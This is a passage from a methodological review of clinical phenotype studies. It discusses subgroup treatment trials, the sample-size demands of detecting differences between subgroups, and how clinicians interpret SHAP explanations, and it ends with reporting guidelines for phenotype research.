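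Mori and colleagues know of only one prospective trial designed specifically to compare treatment responses between the diabetes subtypes. It gave 126 patients with the insulin-deficient subtype and 113 with the insulin-resistant subtype either a GLP-1 receptor agonist or an SGLT2 inhibitor. After six months, the GLP-1 drug had lowered HbA1c by 8.6 mmol/mol more than the other drug in the first subtype and by 7.8 more in the second. This is a difference of 0.8 between subtypes, while the trial's designers had planned for 3.5. The GLP-1 drug's advantage did grow with patients' starting HbA1c, which again favours the continuous measurement over the subtypes. However, the trial's entry criteria made the two groups more alike than usual, and proponents of the subtypes expect the benefits to appear in the heart and kidneys rather than in blood sugar over six months.

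*Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* reports another negative result. It applied the four SENECA types to a randomised trial of 1,089 patients. The hypothesis was that the two more inflamed types, gamma and delta, would benefit most from selenium.

| Type | Deaths within 28 days, selenium | Deaths within 28 days, placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 1 of 10 | 4 of 14 |
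| Beta | 10 of 39 | 4 of 30 |
| Gamma | 28.7% | 25.5% |
| Delta | 29.3% | 27.7% |

Gamma and delta showed no benefit. The most striking contrasts are in the two smallest groups and go in opposite directions, as often happens by chance. The researchers consider these groups too small for a valid conclusion. Someone who read only the alpha row might have started a selenium trial in alpha patients.

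Tests of this kind need many patients. Suppose a trial is just large enough to detect a treatment's overall effect. If its patients are split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' treatment effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients, and four groups of unequal size need even more. A non-significant result in a few hundred patients doesn't show that the groups respond alike.

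In the aortic study, surgeons chose each patient's treatment rather than assigning it at random. In the Neurologically Compromised group, 77.8% of patients died after open surgery, against 9.8% after a stent graft, a tube that surgeons place inside the aorta through a blood vessel. The published percentages imply that about nine patients in this group had open surgery and seven of them died. Surgeons may have chosen open surgery for the patients in the worst condition. The researchers say that these comparisons are confounded and can't show treatment effects.

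They suggest studying whether surgeons should be more selective in this group and perhaps delay repair for patients with severe brain injury. The question is reasonable, but it comes from the group's name. By the Glasgow Coma Score, the Shock group has about the same proportion of deeply unconscious patients, yet the researchers suggest studying earlier surgery for that group.

### How clinicians read SHAP output

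A paper's wording matters less if doctors understand that a SHAP chart shows what influenced the classifier's predictions. There is little evidence on whether they do, and most of it concerns predictions for single patients.

In interviews published in 2025, researchers showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy a SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient. The explanation came from a planned tool for the early detection of cachexia, the severe wasting that can accompany lung cancer. Its chart listed scan measurements, such as the size of particular muscles and the pancreas. Seven clinicians called the features familiar, though some meant only that they knew the names. Ten said they couldn't use the explanation to judge whether the tool was right. The two who said they could were nuclear medicine specialists, who rarely treat these patients themselves.

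In phenotype papers, by contrast, the variables are usually familiar. Doctors know what lactate and blood pressure mean, so they can quickly feel they understand a ranking of them and think of a plausible story about the disease. In the heart failure study, sodium seemed easy to interpret until a clinician asked which patients get a sodium test. Familiar variables may therefore make a ranking easier to misread, although none of these studies tested this.

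In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for patient cases on a computer. Seeing a dose suggested by an AI system strongly changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple feature-importance explanation had no further influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them.

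That last finding weakens the evidence from surveys. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heartbeats increased their trust in the model. The survey recorded agreement with statements, so it can't show whether the trust was deserved. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters, and that those who looked more often were more satisfied. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the nurses understood the rankings. A systematic review cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) found that explanations can raise trust, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending partly on how clear and relevant they are.

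In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular professionals compared three kinds of explanation for an early-warning system in heart failure. They liked SHAP best of the three but preferred a combination, with SHAP for a quick look, counterfactuals for difficult cases and short rules when time is scarce. The researchers warn that using counterfactuals to plan treatment requires clinically meaningful limits on what may change, and they consider training crucial for correct interpretation.

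None of these studies asked doctors to interpret a ranking that explains patient clusters. A useful experiment would give half the doctors the aortic ranking and the other half a ranking from simulated patients without groups, then ask what they would conclude about treatment. If both halves drew equally confident conclusions, the explanation would do little to help them judge the phenotypes. Papers could also avoid some confusion by stating the scale of their SHAP values. The aortic paper doesn't, so readers have to infer from the 1.16 that it is probably log-odds, since a probability can't change by more than 1.

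### Reporting guidance

Guidelines for clinical prediction models only partly fit surrogate studies of patient clusters. TRIPOD+AI is one such guideline, and *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) cites its items on transparent explanation and fairness. Prediction guidelines assume an outcome that exists apart from the predictors, so a surrogate classifier could satisfy such a checklist without any evidence that the clusters are real.

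*Protocol for development of a checklist and guideline for transparent reporting* (2025) describes plans for TRoCA, a reporting checklist for the clustering step. Its rationale is that preprocessing, algorithm settings and the criteria for choosing a solution can all heavily influence the clusters, but papers often report them inadequately. Mori and colleagues recommend another guideline, BePRECISE, for studies that aim to match treatments to patients.

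The most directly useful guidance for phenotype papers comes from osteoarthritis research. van Spil, Bierma-Zeinstra and colleagues (2020), in *A consensus-based framework for conducting and reporting osteoarthritis phenotype research*, assembled 25 experts who agreed on definitions over four rounds of voting and then on a list of items to report. Researchers should report, among other things:

- whether a protocol and an analysis plan existed beforehand
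- the criteria for telling phenotypes apart and for clinical relevance, and whether the researchers fixed them in advance
- how they handled missing data and tested reproducibility
- whether other investigators can get the data and the code

The list does not cover surrogate classifiers or importance scores. A phenotype paper that uses them should also report at least which patients' labels the surrogate was trained on, its fidelity for each cluster, the scale of the SHAP values, the rule for filling in unknown values, and whether the stability test repeated the clustering.

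Van Spil and colleagues also ask researchers to name the stage their study has reached. The stages are developing a measurement, setting hypotheses, testing them, narrow validation, broad validation, and impact analysis, which examines whether using the phenotypes changes doctors' decisions or improves patients' outcomes. The aortic study is at the hypothesis-setting stage, as its researchers acknowledge, but its full title refers to implications for "surgical decision-making", which belong to the impact analysis stage.
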